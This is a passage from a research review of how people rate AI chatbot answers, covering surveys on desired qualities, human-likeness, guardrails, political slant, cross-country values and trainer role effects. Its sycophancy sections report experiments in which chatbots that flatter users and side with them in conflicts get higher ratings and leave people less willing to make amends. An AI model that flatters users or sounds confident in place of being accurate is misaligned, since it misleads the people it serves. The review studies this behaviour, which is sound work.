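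Political attitudes also made a modest difference. In Germany, each step to the right on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.16 points less support for reducing bias, so the model predicts about one point more support on the far left than on the far right. The American figure was 0.11 per step. The researchers write that ideology predicts support for the aspirational aim in the US, but their separate models for each country show this link in Germany and not in the US, where Democratic supporters rated the aim only slightly higher than others did. In Germany, people who strongly support free speech rated all four aims as more important, although they might be expected to oppose such adjustments. The researchers suggest that people may not regard AI output as speech that deserves protection. Another possibility is that people who choose high numbers on one question also choose them on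 the next.

Country, politics, AI use and the other characteristics together explained 13% of the variation in ratings of accuracy and 4% in ratings of the aspirational aim. A person's background is therefore a weak predictor of what they expect from AI.

### What a rating near the ceiling can show

Before they talked to any model, PRISM participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate a longer list of qualities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* gives averages for 1,396 of them, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 35. Helpfulness came first with 89.6, followed by factuality (88.7), fluency (86.8), safety (80.5), diversity of viewpoints (76.0) and creativity (69.8). Reflecting the participant's own values came last with 54.2.

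These ratings show that very few people consider helpfulness or factuality unimportant, and that people care much less, on average, about having an AI that shares their values. People also disagreed more about safety than about helpfulness. The standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically fall from the average, was 25 points for safety and 14 for helpfulness. Safety's average rating was 80 out of 100, so a spread that wide means that a minority must have rated it far lower than the rest.

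The ratings can't show whether people would choose helpfulness over factuality when the two conflict. The averages are less than one point apart, and a participant who gives both 100 hasn't indicated which she would give up. The ratings also can't distinguish someone who cares a great deal about facts from someone who cares only about facts, because both will move the slider to the end.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu partly correct for this by subtracting a person's average rating from each of her seven ratings and dividing by her standard deviation. Someone who rates factuality 95, with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 5, gets a score of 1 for it. So does someone who rates it 80, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. These scores show each person's relative priorities, but they discard any real difference in how much people care. They also can't be calculated for the 33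 participants who gave all seven qualities the same rating.

### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM also had an open question, in which participants imagined instructing an AI how to behave, whatever the task, and described in two to five sentences what it should and shouldn't do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recorded which of about 50 values appeared in each of the 1,500 answers, which averaged 40 words.

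Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. Friendliness and support came next (23%), then usefulness and politeness (22% each) and protection from harm (21%). The most common objection, raised by 18%, was to an AI that takes sides or tries to influence its users.

These percentages show what comes to mind first, which is different from what the sliders measure. The same people rated factuality at nearly 89 on average, yet 51% didn't mention truthfulness unprompted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may leave out what they take for granted, so the 51% can't be counted as indifferent to truth. The percentages also depend on how the coder interpreted each answer. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to separate 49% from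 23%, but not to rank values a point or two apart.

Open answers let people explain what they mean, but most of those who asked for truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted the AI to gather all sides and let users decide. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Some asked for knowledge even if it is unpopular, or rejected "political correctness" that gets in its way. Many also wanted the AI to admit when it is unsure.

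These requests conflict on questions where nearly all experts agree but a vocal minority doesn't. An answer that states the consensus with references would satisfy people who want expert sources. People who want all sides might find it incomplete, and some who want unpopular truths might see it as proof of censorship. A developer can't satisfy all of them by making the model "more truthful".

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked for differences between groups. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and men were about 12 points less likely than others to ask for friendliness and support. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and treat these results as leads for further work.

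### Should a chatbot behave like a person?

In the open answers, 229 people (15%) mentioned human-likeness. Of these, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Supporters mostly asked for a friendly tone or natural conversation. One participant wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few worried that it would replace human relationships.

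For *Should AI systems behave like people?*, a study by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies the risks of AI, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,583 UK adults in March 2024. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about text chatbots on a seven-point scale. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, so the researchers wrote two opposite versions of each one. For example, half the respondents read that it is OK to be rude to a chatbot, and the other half read that it is wrong. The researchers then reversed one half's answers before combining them, so that the tendency to agree pushed the two halves' results in opposite directions.

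Most respondents were sceptical of human-like behaviour:

- 61% opposed a chatbot expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, and 19% found it acceptable.
- 65% opposed people forming relationships with AI even if it might ease loneliness, and 17% disagreed with that view.
- 64% thought that chatbots should not swear or use slang, and 19% disagreed.
- 48% were glad that chatbots are quite stiff and formal, and 22% preferred something more informal.

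Yet 52% had no problem with a chatbot saying it was "happy to help", and only 26% objected. This helps to explain why the PRISM answers look more favourable. The term "human-like" covers both a warm, natural tone and a machine's claim to be lonely, and people can want the first while objecting to the second.

The AI Security Institute also found a lot of uncertainty. For three of the four questions about beliefs and emotions, and all four about whether an AI can be responsible for its actions, the most common response was "neither agree nor disagree / don't know". That option combines people who considered the question and took a middle position with people who have never thought about it. The researchers excluded respondents who chose it for every question, so the published figures somewhat understate how many people had no view.

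Meta instead gave people time to form a view. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a Community Forum the company held in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals about chatbots. They spent a weekend discussing the proposals in small groups by video and questioning experts, and answered the same survey before and after. A control group of 1,108 people took only the surveys.

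The table shows the percentage in favour of a human-like chatbot under three wordings, before and after the discussions.

| Wording | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be human-like | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |

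After the discussions, support was 33 to 43 points higher for proposals in which the user knew, a far larger difference than the weekend made to most answers. In every country, more people favoured chatbots that are "as human-like as possible" with the user's knowledge than human-like chatbots in general, even though the first proposal goes further. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants didn't object to human-likeness as long as the user was informed. Participants may also have used the contrast between the two proposals to show how much they cared about being told, in which case the figures are weaker evidence of how human they want a chatbot to be.

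Chang and colleagues are optimistic in regarding their weighted results as generalisable to each country's population. Of the people YouGov first interviewed, 9.4% took part. Weighting can correct for their age, gender and education, but not fully for their willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

### Guardrails and offensive answers

Guardrails are the restrictions that make a chatbot refuse or soften some answers. In their open answers, 11% of PRISM participants mentioned guardrails. Of those participants, 65% wanted guardrails and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. The remaining 11% had mixed feelings. Some had seen a system flag their own fiction as harmful, and others wanted warnings that users could override.

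Meta's participants also distinguished between what a chatbot does by default and what it may do on request. After the discussions, between 66% and 73% in each country agreed that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default". In Spain and the US, 51% also agreed that all chatbots should be able to give answers that some people might find offensive, as long as users are informed. At least one in six participants in those two countries must have supported both proposals, which is coherent if they want a cautious default that users can change. Many PRISM participants wrote the same kind of rule into their instructions, for example that the AI should avoid aggressive language unless the user asks for it.

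Experience with chatbots may affect these views. In the UK survey, 48% thought chatbots should decline to answer questions on controversial topics and 30% disagreed. Support for refusal was higher among people who had never used a chatbot, who made up about a third of respondents. Chatbot use has grown since, so expectations stated in 2023 and early 2024 may be out of date.

### The public and AI practitioners

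More recently, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) in 2025. The public was much more negative, with 83% thinking that AI was having a bad effect on society, compared with 46% of practitioners. Most people in both groups (90% of the public and 64% of practitioners) said companies should not be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. About three quarters of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with about a third of practitioners.

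These figures are poor estimates of national opinion. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media and a site for exchanging survey responses, and 30% of their "public" worked in technology. In Meta's forum, by contrast, 50% to 78% of participants, depending on the country, thought before the discussions that AI had a positive impact. The surveys differ in year, wording and recruitment, so the gap can't be attributed to a change in opinion.

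The comparison suggests that developers shouldn't treat their own views as a stand-in for the public's. But it mostly covers how companies build AI and how AI affects society, rather than how a system should answer. Someone who resents how a company obtained its training data may have no complaint about the system's answers.

### What general questions miss

As with the criteria in the CoVal data, people in most of these surveys could ask for everything they wanted, even though some of their wishes conflict. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that making a language model warmer made it less accurate. Many PRISM participants asked for a kind or supportive AI and many asked for a truthful one, but nobody told them that they might have to choose. A survey could force some choices by having people divide 100 points among the qualities. But they would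 still be weighing warmth against accuracy in general, without knowing how much of one they would lose by getting more of the other in a given answer.

Meta's briefing materials set out trade-offs, but participants still judged each proposal separately, and some of the results fit together oddly. After the discussions, 78% of Brazilians agreed that chatbots should keep to friendly companionship and avoid romantic relationships, yet 64% agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law. At least 42% must have supported both. Many people probably approved of freedom in the abstract without thinking of romance, since only 38% supported a similar proposal that mentioned it. A less likely explanation is that they thought users should be free to try and chatbots should decline.

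People can also agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it. In the UK survey, 68% agreed that a customer service chat should make clear whether the agent is human or artificial, and 16% disagreed. Meta's forum asked how often a chatbot should tell users what it is, and no option won a majority in any country. Before the discussions, the most common choice among Americans was a reminder with every response (34%). Afterwards, 19% wanted this, and more people preferred a reminder every few questions or a single notice at sign-up.

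Asking people whether AI should be accurate would also not show which sources they want it to use. After the discussions, 84% of German participants approved of chatbots drawing on peer-reviewed science or major news outlets, but only 51% approved of information from the user's national organisations. Brazilian participants approved of the two almost equally (68% and 69%).

People may also fail to recognise the quality they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is far too small to show how often this happens. In another conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. That user and an epidemiologist could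 both set an importance slider for factuality to 100 while disagreeing about which replies are factual.

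## What do people reward when they see actual answers?

People tend to give higher scores to AI answers that are longer, more relevant and better formatted, and to answers that take their side in a dispute. Researchers could not have predicted all of this from surveys, because surveys rarely include questions about length or formatting and few people say they want an AI that flatters them.

Some of these findings are correlations in answers that models happened to give, while others are effects researchers measured by editing answers or instructing a model to behave differently.

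### Features of highly rated answers

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared what 1,396 PRISM participants had said mattered to them with how the same people scored 29,347 answers. They computed twelve features from each answer's text. Seven were meant to match the qualities in PRISM's survey, such as factuality and safety. The survey had not asked about the other five.

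The table shows how much higher an answer scored when a feature was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between answers to the same prompt. The figures are adjusted for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | In the survey? | Difference in score (1–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
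| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Caution and caveats | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association, but it explains only a small part of why people scored one answer above another. In half the conversations, the highest and lowest scores were at least 52 points apart. The model and screen position together accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The rest reflects noise and things the features don't measure, such as whether the answer was correct.

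The PRISM researchers had asked the models for about 50 words, so half the answers had 57 words or fewer. The preference for longer answers suggests that people prefer a full paragraph to two sentences, but it doesn't show that they would prefer 800 words to 400.

The link between length and score was stronger when the prompt was long, and 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, where a short answer probably leaves more out. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model. The longer one still tended to score higher, though by less (1.84 points), and scores in those turns were closer together in general. These correlations can't show whether participants liked length itself or what the extra words contained.

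### Do people reward what they say matters?

If stated priorities carry over to ratings, participants who care a lot about factuality should reward factual answers more than other participants do. Testing this requires a measure of how factual each answer is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried three ways of measuring factuality and the other six qualities in the survey, and the result depended on which they used.

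The text measure was a single feature chosen to match the survey item. For factuality, it counted numbers and capitalised words (other than the first word of a sentence) per 100 words. An answer that mentions Paris and 1889 scores well even if the date is wrong.

The weighted mix combined all twelve features. The researchers weighted each one by how well it predicted participants' ratings of how factual the winning answers were. If people rated longer answers as more factual, length would add to an answer's factuality score.

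The perception measure was the average factuality that other participants had perceived in answers from the same model. It did not use the text of the answers. The researchers calculated these averages from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each rating that the rater's own priorities predicted, in case people who care about factuality tend to perceive more of it.

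They then estimated how many extra points a quality earned from people who gave it higher priority. The average across the seven qualities was 0.93 for the perception measure, 0.42 for the weighted mix and 0.08 for the text measure, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants who gave factuality high priority gave relatively higher scores to models that other people found factual, but not to answers with more names and numbers.

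One likely reason is that most of the text measures were poor. The count of names and numbers was barely related to how factual participants found an answer, whereas length was among the strongest predictors. The count of cautious phrases didn't predict how safe people found an answer. Researchers who used only the text measures could have wrongly concluded that people don't know what they want.

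The perception measure has problems too. It describes a model rather than a single answer, and some of its advantage may come from averaging over many raters, which removes noise that the other two measures still contain. Models that people found factual also tended to be the ones they found helpful, fluent and creative, so the match might have reflected a liking for good models in general. Two checks suggest this isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as factuality with perceived creativity, the average fell to −0.06. When they removed what the seven perceptions had in common, a smaller but clear match of 0.29 remained.

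So people seem to reward the qualities they say they want, as they and others perceive them. But perceptions of a quality like factuality can be wrong. If people take length as a sign of factual content, a model can be rewarded for factuality just for writing longer answers.

### Requests for shorter answers and the value of personal information

Some participants also mentioned length when they commented on their conversations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used search rules to find these comments, and identified requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. The true shares must be higher, since the rules missed roughly four in five of the requests that an independent reader found.

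People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. The average reward for length was 5.56 points, and it fell by 0.78 points for each standard deviation increase in how often people asked. Most people who occasionally asked for brevity therefore still scored longer answers higher. On these estimates, only someone who asked for shorter answers in almost every conversation would not have rewarded length. The link also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just explaining scores they had already given.

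People's requests about a conversation didn't predict whether they had favored shorter or longer answers in it. One possible reason is that people complain about length when all the answers are too long, which leaves no short answer to reward.

Participants' relative priorities among the seven survey qualities added no further information about how much they rewarded length. This makes sense, since "produces factual and informative responses" doesn't indicate how many words a person wants. Developers might therefore learn more from a specific question about length than from another general question about values.

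The researchers then tested how much knowing about an individual helps predict their ratings. A model trained on everybody's ratings, with no personal information, ranked 65.8% of pairs of new answers the same way the participant did. The most useful personal information was the participant's comments on other conversations, which raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the general model with a better one, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. No method of adding participants' stated priorities produced a detectable gain.

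*PRISM-X* (2026) provides similar evidence. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu, it re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's.

People do not all want the same answers. The typical person's reward for length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, and individuals' stable rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would consistently prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal. PRISM's histories are too short to identify those people, so the small gain of 0.13 points does not show how much more researchers could learn from a long history.

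### Agreement and flattery

The most developed experiments are on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

Two of the experiments used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose four posts in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. They used a version of GPT-4o from before the update that users criticised as too flattering. Its original reply served as the sycophantic one, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. GPT-4o then rewrote that reply to say the writer was in the wrong, using a human commenter's arguments but keeping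 its own style. Participants imagined they had written the post and read one of the two replies, chosen at random.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher people rated the sycophantic version on scales from 1 to 7.

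| Task | Participants | Quality of the response | Likelihood of using the AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply about an imagined conflict | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Read a reply labelled as coming from an AI or a person | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Discussed their own conflict with an AI | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

(In the second row, the last column refers to the adviser, whether AI or human.)

These effects come from experimentally manipulated answers, so they support a causal claim that the PRISM correlations can't. Taking the user's side raised the ratings and changed what participants thought of their own behaviour. In the third experiment, participants who used the sycophantic AI were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They therefore judged the quality of the advice after it had changed their view of the conflict.

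It is less clear what the higher ratings show about what people want, because the comparison was with an AI that took the opposite side. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because they had found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. In the third experiment, the critical AI condemned participants' actions whatever they told it. Some participants had presumably behaved well and had good reason to rate it low. The gap of 0.46 points could therefore come partly from a liking for flattery and partly from a justified dislike of unfair criticism.

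*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes the missing comparison. In the experiment described earlier, 500 participants chose between flattering, neutral, and challenging chatbots. A majority (54.6%) chose the flattering one, well above the third expected by chance, while about 45% chose one of the other two. Those who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

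The same paper shows how this differs from what people say they want. In another of its studies, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be to them when discussing a personal problem. They valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but practical advice about equally from both. Then 391 other people discussed a problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. They rated the flattering one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but no higher for practical advice. The flattering chatbot was rated higher only for things people had said they mainly wanted from other people, yet most chose to continue with it when they could.

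This preference may also depend on the task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot and noticed no difference in how helpful or reliable the two were. But they rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas, keeping them engaged and improving their work. Flattery is probably less attractive when people have a problem to solve than when they want someone to take their side.

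These novices also seemed largely unaware of the sycophancy, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair". Yet people can spot sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 99% of the less sycophantic chatbots' ratings would fall below the average for the highly sycophantic ones. When an experimenter asks only about quality, people may therefore rate flattering answers highly even though they would have recognised the flattery if asked. These findings don't establish whether they would then have rated the answers lower.

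### Warmth and constructive criticism

A developer might hope to avoid flattery by having the AI disagree kindly. Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this in one experiment with 804 participants. They wrote each verdict in two styles, one warm and informal, like a close friend, and the other neutral and machine-like, so some participants read that they were wrong in a friendly tone and others read the same verdict in a flat one.

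The friendly style had no detectable effect on how people rated the quality of the response or on whether they would use the AI again. It changed only how much moral trust they placed in the AI, and that effect depended on the reply's verdict on the user's behaviour. Because the sample was split four ways, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point. Even so, the verdict mattered more than the friendly style.

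A reply that explains the other person's view and suggests a way to apologise may be useful even in a flat tone, but these experiments didn't vary constructiveness separately from warmth. The challenging chatbot in the three-way choice comes closer to testing this, since it questioned users' views and offered counterarguments without telling them that they were wrong. It had the same instructions on tone as the other two, so the minority who chose it seem to have wanted the challenge itself.

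### Confidence and hedging

The evidence on confidence is weaker and mixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. An AI trained on such judgments could learn to sound certain instead of becoming more accurate.

Cautious phrases and caveats made almost no difference to scores in PRISM (see the first table), whereas we would expect a penalty if people simply preferred confidence. The margin of error rules out an average penalty of more than about 0.3 points per standard deviation. But this is a correlation across very different answers, and counting words doesn't separate useful warnings, which people may reward, from empty ones, which they may dislike.

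Participants in OpenAI's public-input study also tended to agree with its principle that a model should express uncertainty. They were ranking answers to prompts where the best response was a matter of opinion, so they may have welcomed answers that acknowledged this. Someone asking a factual question may still see a hesitant answer as a sign of ignorance. To test this, researchers would need to show people the same claims in confident and hedged wording, and vary whether the claims are true. If people reward confidence equally for true and false claims, their ratings are a poor guide to how an AI should express doubt.

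### Refusals

Refusals and disclaimers carried the clearest penalty in PRISM's natural outputs, at 2.14 points per standard deviation. The feature counts phrases typical of refusals and of disclaimers about being an AI. These often appear together, so the penalty could reflect annoyance at the disclaimer or just the lack of an answer.

The penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics. This is loosely consistent with the UK survey described earlier, in which more people favoured declining to answer such questions than opposed it. However, many PRISM participants lived outside the UK and chose the topic themselves, presumably because they wanted to discuss it.

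Chen, Zheng and Zhu detected complaints about refusal or evasion, in participants' own words, from only 3% of them. Participants differed more in how strongly they penalised refusals than in how they weighed any other feature except length.

### Political slant

In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge which way AI answers leaned. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed participants pairs of anonymous answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, about 18 each.

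Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

These judgments measure perceived slant, but people may like a slant they notice. A Democrat may find an answer left-leaning and also think it the best one. The researchers got closer to measuring preferences by instructing the models to be neutral. The models then gave more ambivalent answers, participants perceived less of a left-wing slant, and Republicans in particular became modestly more interested in using the models. This is an experimental result, but the instruction may also have made the answers longer or more informative, which could help explain the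 added interest.

Any measure of perceived slant also depends on where people put the centre. If most participants mistook an accurate statement for a partisan one, they would report bias where there was none. The researchers think this doesn't explain their results, because their questions mostly involved trade-offs between values that facts can't settle, and members of both parties saw the slant. That agreement makes the finding hard to dismiss as one side's complaint. It is weaker evidence about how neutral an answer should be, because the researchers didn't ask participants to give anything up for neutrality.

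Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that, without better tools, technology executives will in effect decide these models' political direction. Ratings by members of both parties would at least give those executives an outside check.

### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* looked more broadly at whether the public's rankings match the company's written rules. About a third of its roughly 1,000 participants lived in the US, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan.

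Participants had ranked answers without seeing the Spec, so OpenAI gave it to a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model rank the answers according to it. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

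The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. Many of the Spec's rules are open to interpretation, such as the one that models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. Where the Spec was vague, the ranking model may have favoured the kinds of answers people usually like, which would make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec could test this. If agreement stayed close to 80%, the Spec would have contributed little to it.

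OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a language model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, though a researcher can't read responses from hundreds of thousands of people.

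OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news report, says that the company updated its guidance on political content. Internal reviewers considered wider risks, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they agreed with the final wording. A participant who ranked a frank political answer first might still oppose a general rule that allows such answers. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's ways of getting public feedback.

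### Differences between countries and groups

The largest comparison of countries is the survey by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, who asked 15,000 people to choose between answers that expressed different values. The researchers scored each choice as 1 if the answer expressed secular values, 0 if it expressed traditional ones and 0.5 if it was balanced, then averaged each person's choices. They did the same for self-expression and survival values.

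In all five countries, most people's scores were near the balanced middle, but a substantial number fell towards each combination of extremes. A person's country was therefore a poor predictor of which answers they would choose, since someone in France might prefer a traditional answer and someone in India a secular one.

Part of this variety must be due to chance. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts concerned these values, so a score on one scale rests on about seven choices if the prompts were evenly divided across the scales. If everyone chose at random among the three answers, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and roughly a third of people would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. Only variation beyond this level shows real disagreement.

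The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less. In English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expression side. On both scales, 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score. The other 59% scored below the models' range on at least one scale, so the 41% doesn't measure how many of the models' answers people liked. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

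Zhang and colleagues then built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English, and the median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how a group disagrees about them. Participants were trained and paid between $28 and $90 an hour through a data-labelling company, which makes them closer to professional raters than to poll respondents. They explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. One participant preferred an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace.

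What a model could learn depended heavily on how varied the answers were. In a separate test, a language model replaced the raters and always chose the answer closer to a given set of values, such as traditional ones. Models trained on its choices among ordinary sampled answers expressed those values hardly more than before. When the answers had been written to differ in values, the trained models beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. A group whose preferred answers rarely appear among the options will therefore have little influence on a model, however many of its members take part.

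Demographic groups generally differ less than one might expect in what they reward. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu added participants' background and experience with AI to their model of PRISM ratings, its accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points. This information should have helped if, say, older and younger people had rewarded clearly different features. The model probably learned chance patterns that didn't hold for new people. In the sycophancy experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that some traits, including gender and how much people used AI, were related to how highly they rated the AI. But none of the traits they tested, including demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, detectably changed how much the sycophantic version gained.

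Neither result rules out differences on particular topics. Most PRISM conversations were not about politics, and the sycophancy experiments concerned private disputes, which give conservatives and liberals little reason to disagree. The clearest political difference so far is that the instruction to be neutral reduced perceived slant more among Republicans than among Democrats, though the two groups had agreed on which way the original answers leaned.

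## How much do the instructions and the assigned role shape the feedback?

People give different feedback when they believe an AI will learn from it. In bargaining experiments, participants who thought they were training an AI turned down money that others accepted. Hints about what the researchers hope to find usually have a much smaller effect, at least in ordinary surveys. A simulated feedback experiment that asks people to train an AI gives them a role and may also give them a hint, so it is hard to tell which one caused a result.

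### Demand effects, social desirability and role effects

Suppose a chatbot answers a question with a crude joke, and a participant penalises the answer even though she finds it funny. She may have noticed that many answers in the study are offensive, guessed that the researchers want these penalised, and gone along with it. This is a demand effect, a change in responses caused by what participants think the researcher expects or wants.

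She may instead have worried about looking like someone who enjoys crude jokes. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. It doesn't depend on what she thinks the study is for, and it can work against a demand effect. If the researchers let slip that they expect people to like the joke, wanting to help them would raise her rating, but wanting to look good would lower it.

Or she may think that an AI shouldn't tell this joke to everyone who asks, including children. In that case, her penalty is a role effect. The researchers asked her to act as a trainer, and she answered sincerely as one, but her answer doesn't show what she would like to read herself.

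Researchers can reduce demand effects by hiding their hypothesis from participants, and they can reduce social desirability bias by letting people answer anonymously. They don't need to remove a role effect, as long as they state the role and don't present a trainer's judgments as a user's.

Survey researchers can also estimate social desirability bias with a list experiment. In a feedback study, half the participants could see four harmless answers and report only how many they would be happy to receive. The other half would see the same four plus the crude joke. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people would be happy to receive the joke, although no individual has admitted it. The difference between this figure and the share who say so openly is an estimate of the bias. The method needs a large sample because people vary in how many of the harmless answers they like, which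 adds a lot of noise.

### Training an AI to bargain

The best evidence on the trainer's role comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

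*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU. Participants responded to offers from other people and from an AI. The researchers told only some of them that their choices would train an AI proposer. Those who thought they were training an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit from the training themselves.

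An earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), describes two such experiments. Participants played 24 rounds as responder, and in each round they received an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers of up to $3 as unfair. In the training condition, a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" appeared in every round. The researchers told participants that they would meet the AI in a later session with a larger bonus, but not how it would learn from them.

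In the first experiment, the 110 trainers rejected more unfair offers than the 103 people in the control group, and the two groups treated fair offers alike. The trainers may have been trying to get better offers for themselves in the later session. The second experiment therefore included a group whose AI would face only other people. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both rejected more than the control group.

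The reported test statistics imply that acceptance of unfair offers differed by about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, it differed by about 0.62 for people training an AI for themselves and 0.69 for those training it for others. These are substantial differences for an instruction and a small icon to produce.

Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little, however. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. If each amount came up equally often, rejecting every unfair offer cost about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so trainers might reject fewer of them if doing so cost more. In a typical simulated feedback experiment, participants lose nothing by imposing a penalty, so they have even less reason to hold back.

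In the 2024 experiments, participants also played again after learning that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had been trainers kept rejecting more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. Some participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have made them pay more attention to fairness. Under any of these explanations, researchers who have people act first as trainers and then as users can't treat the second set of responses as unaffected by the first.

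### Follow-up studies

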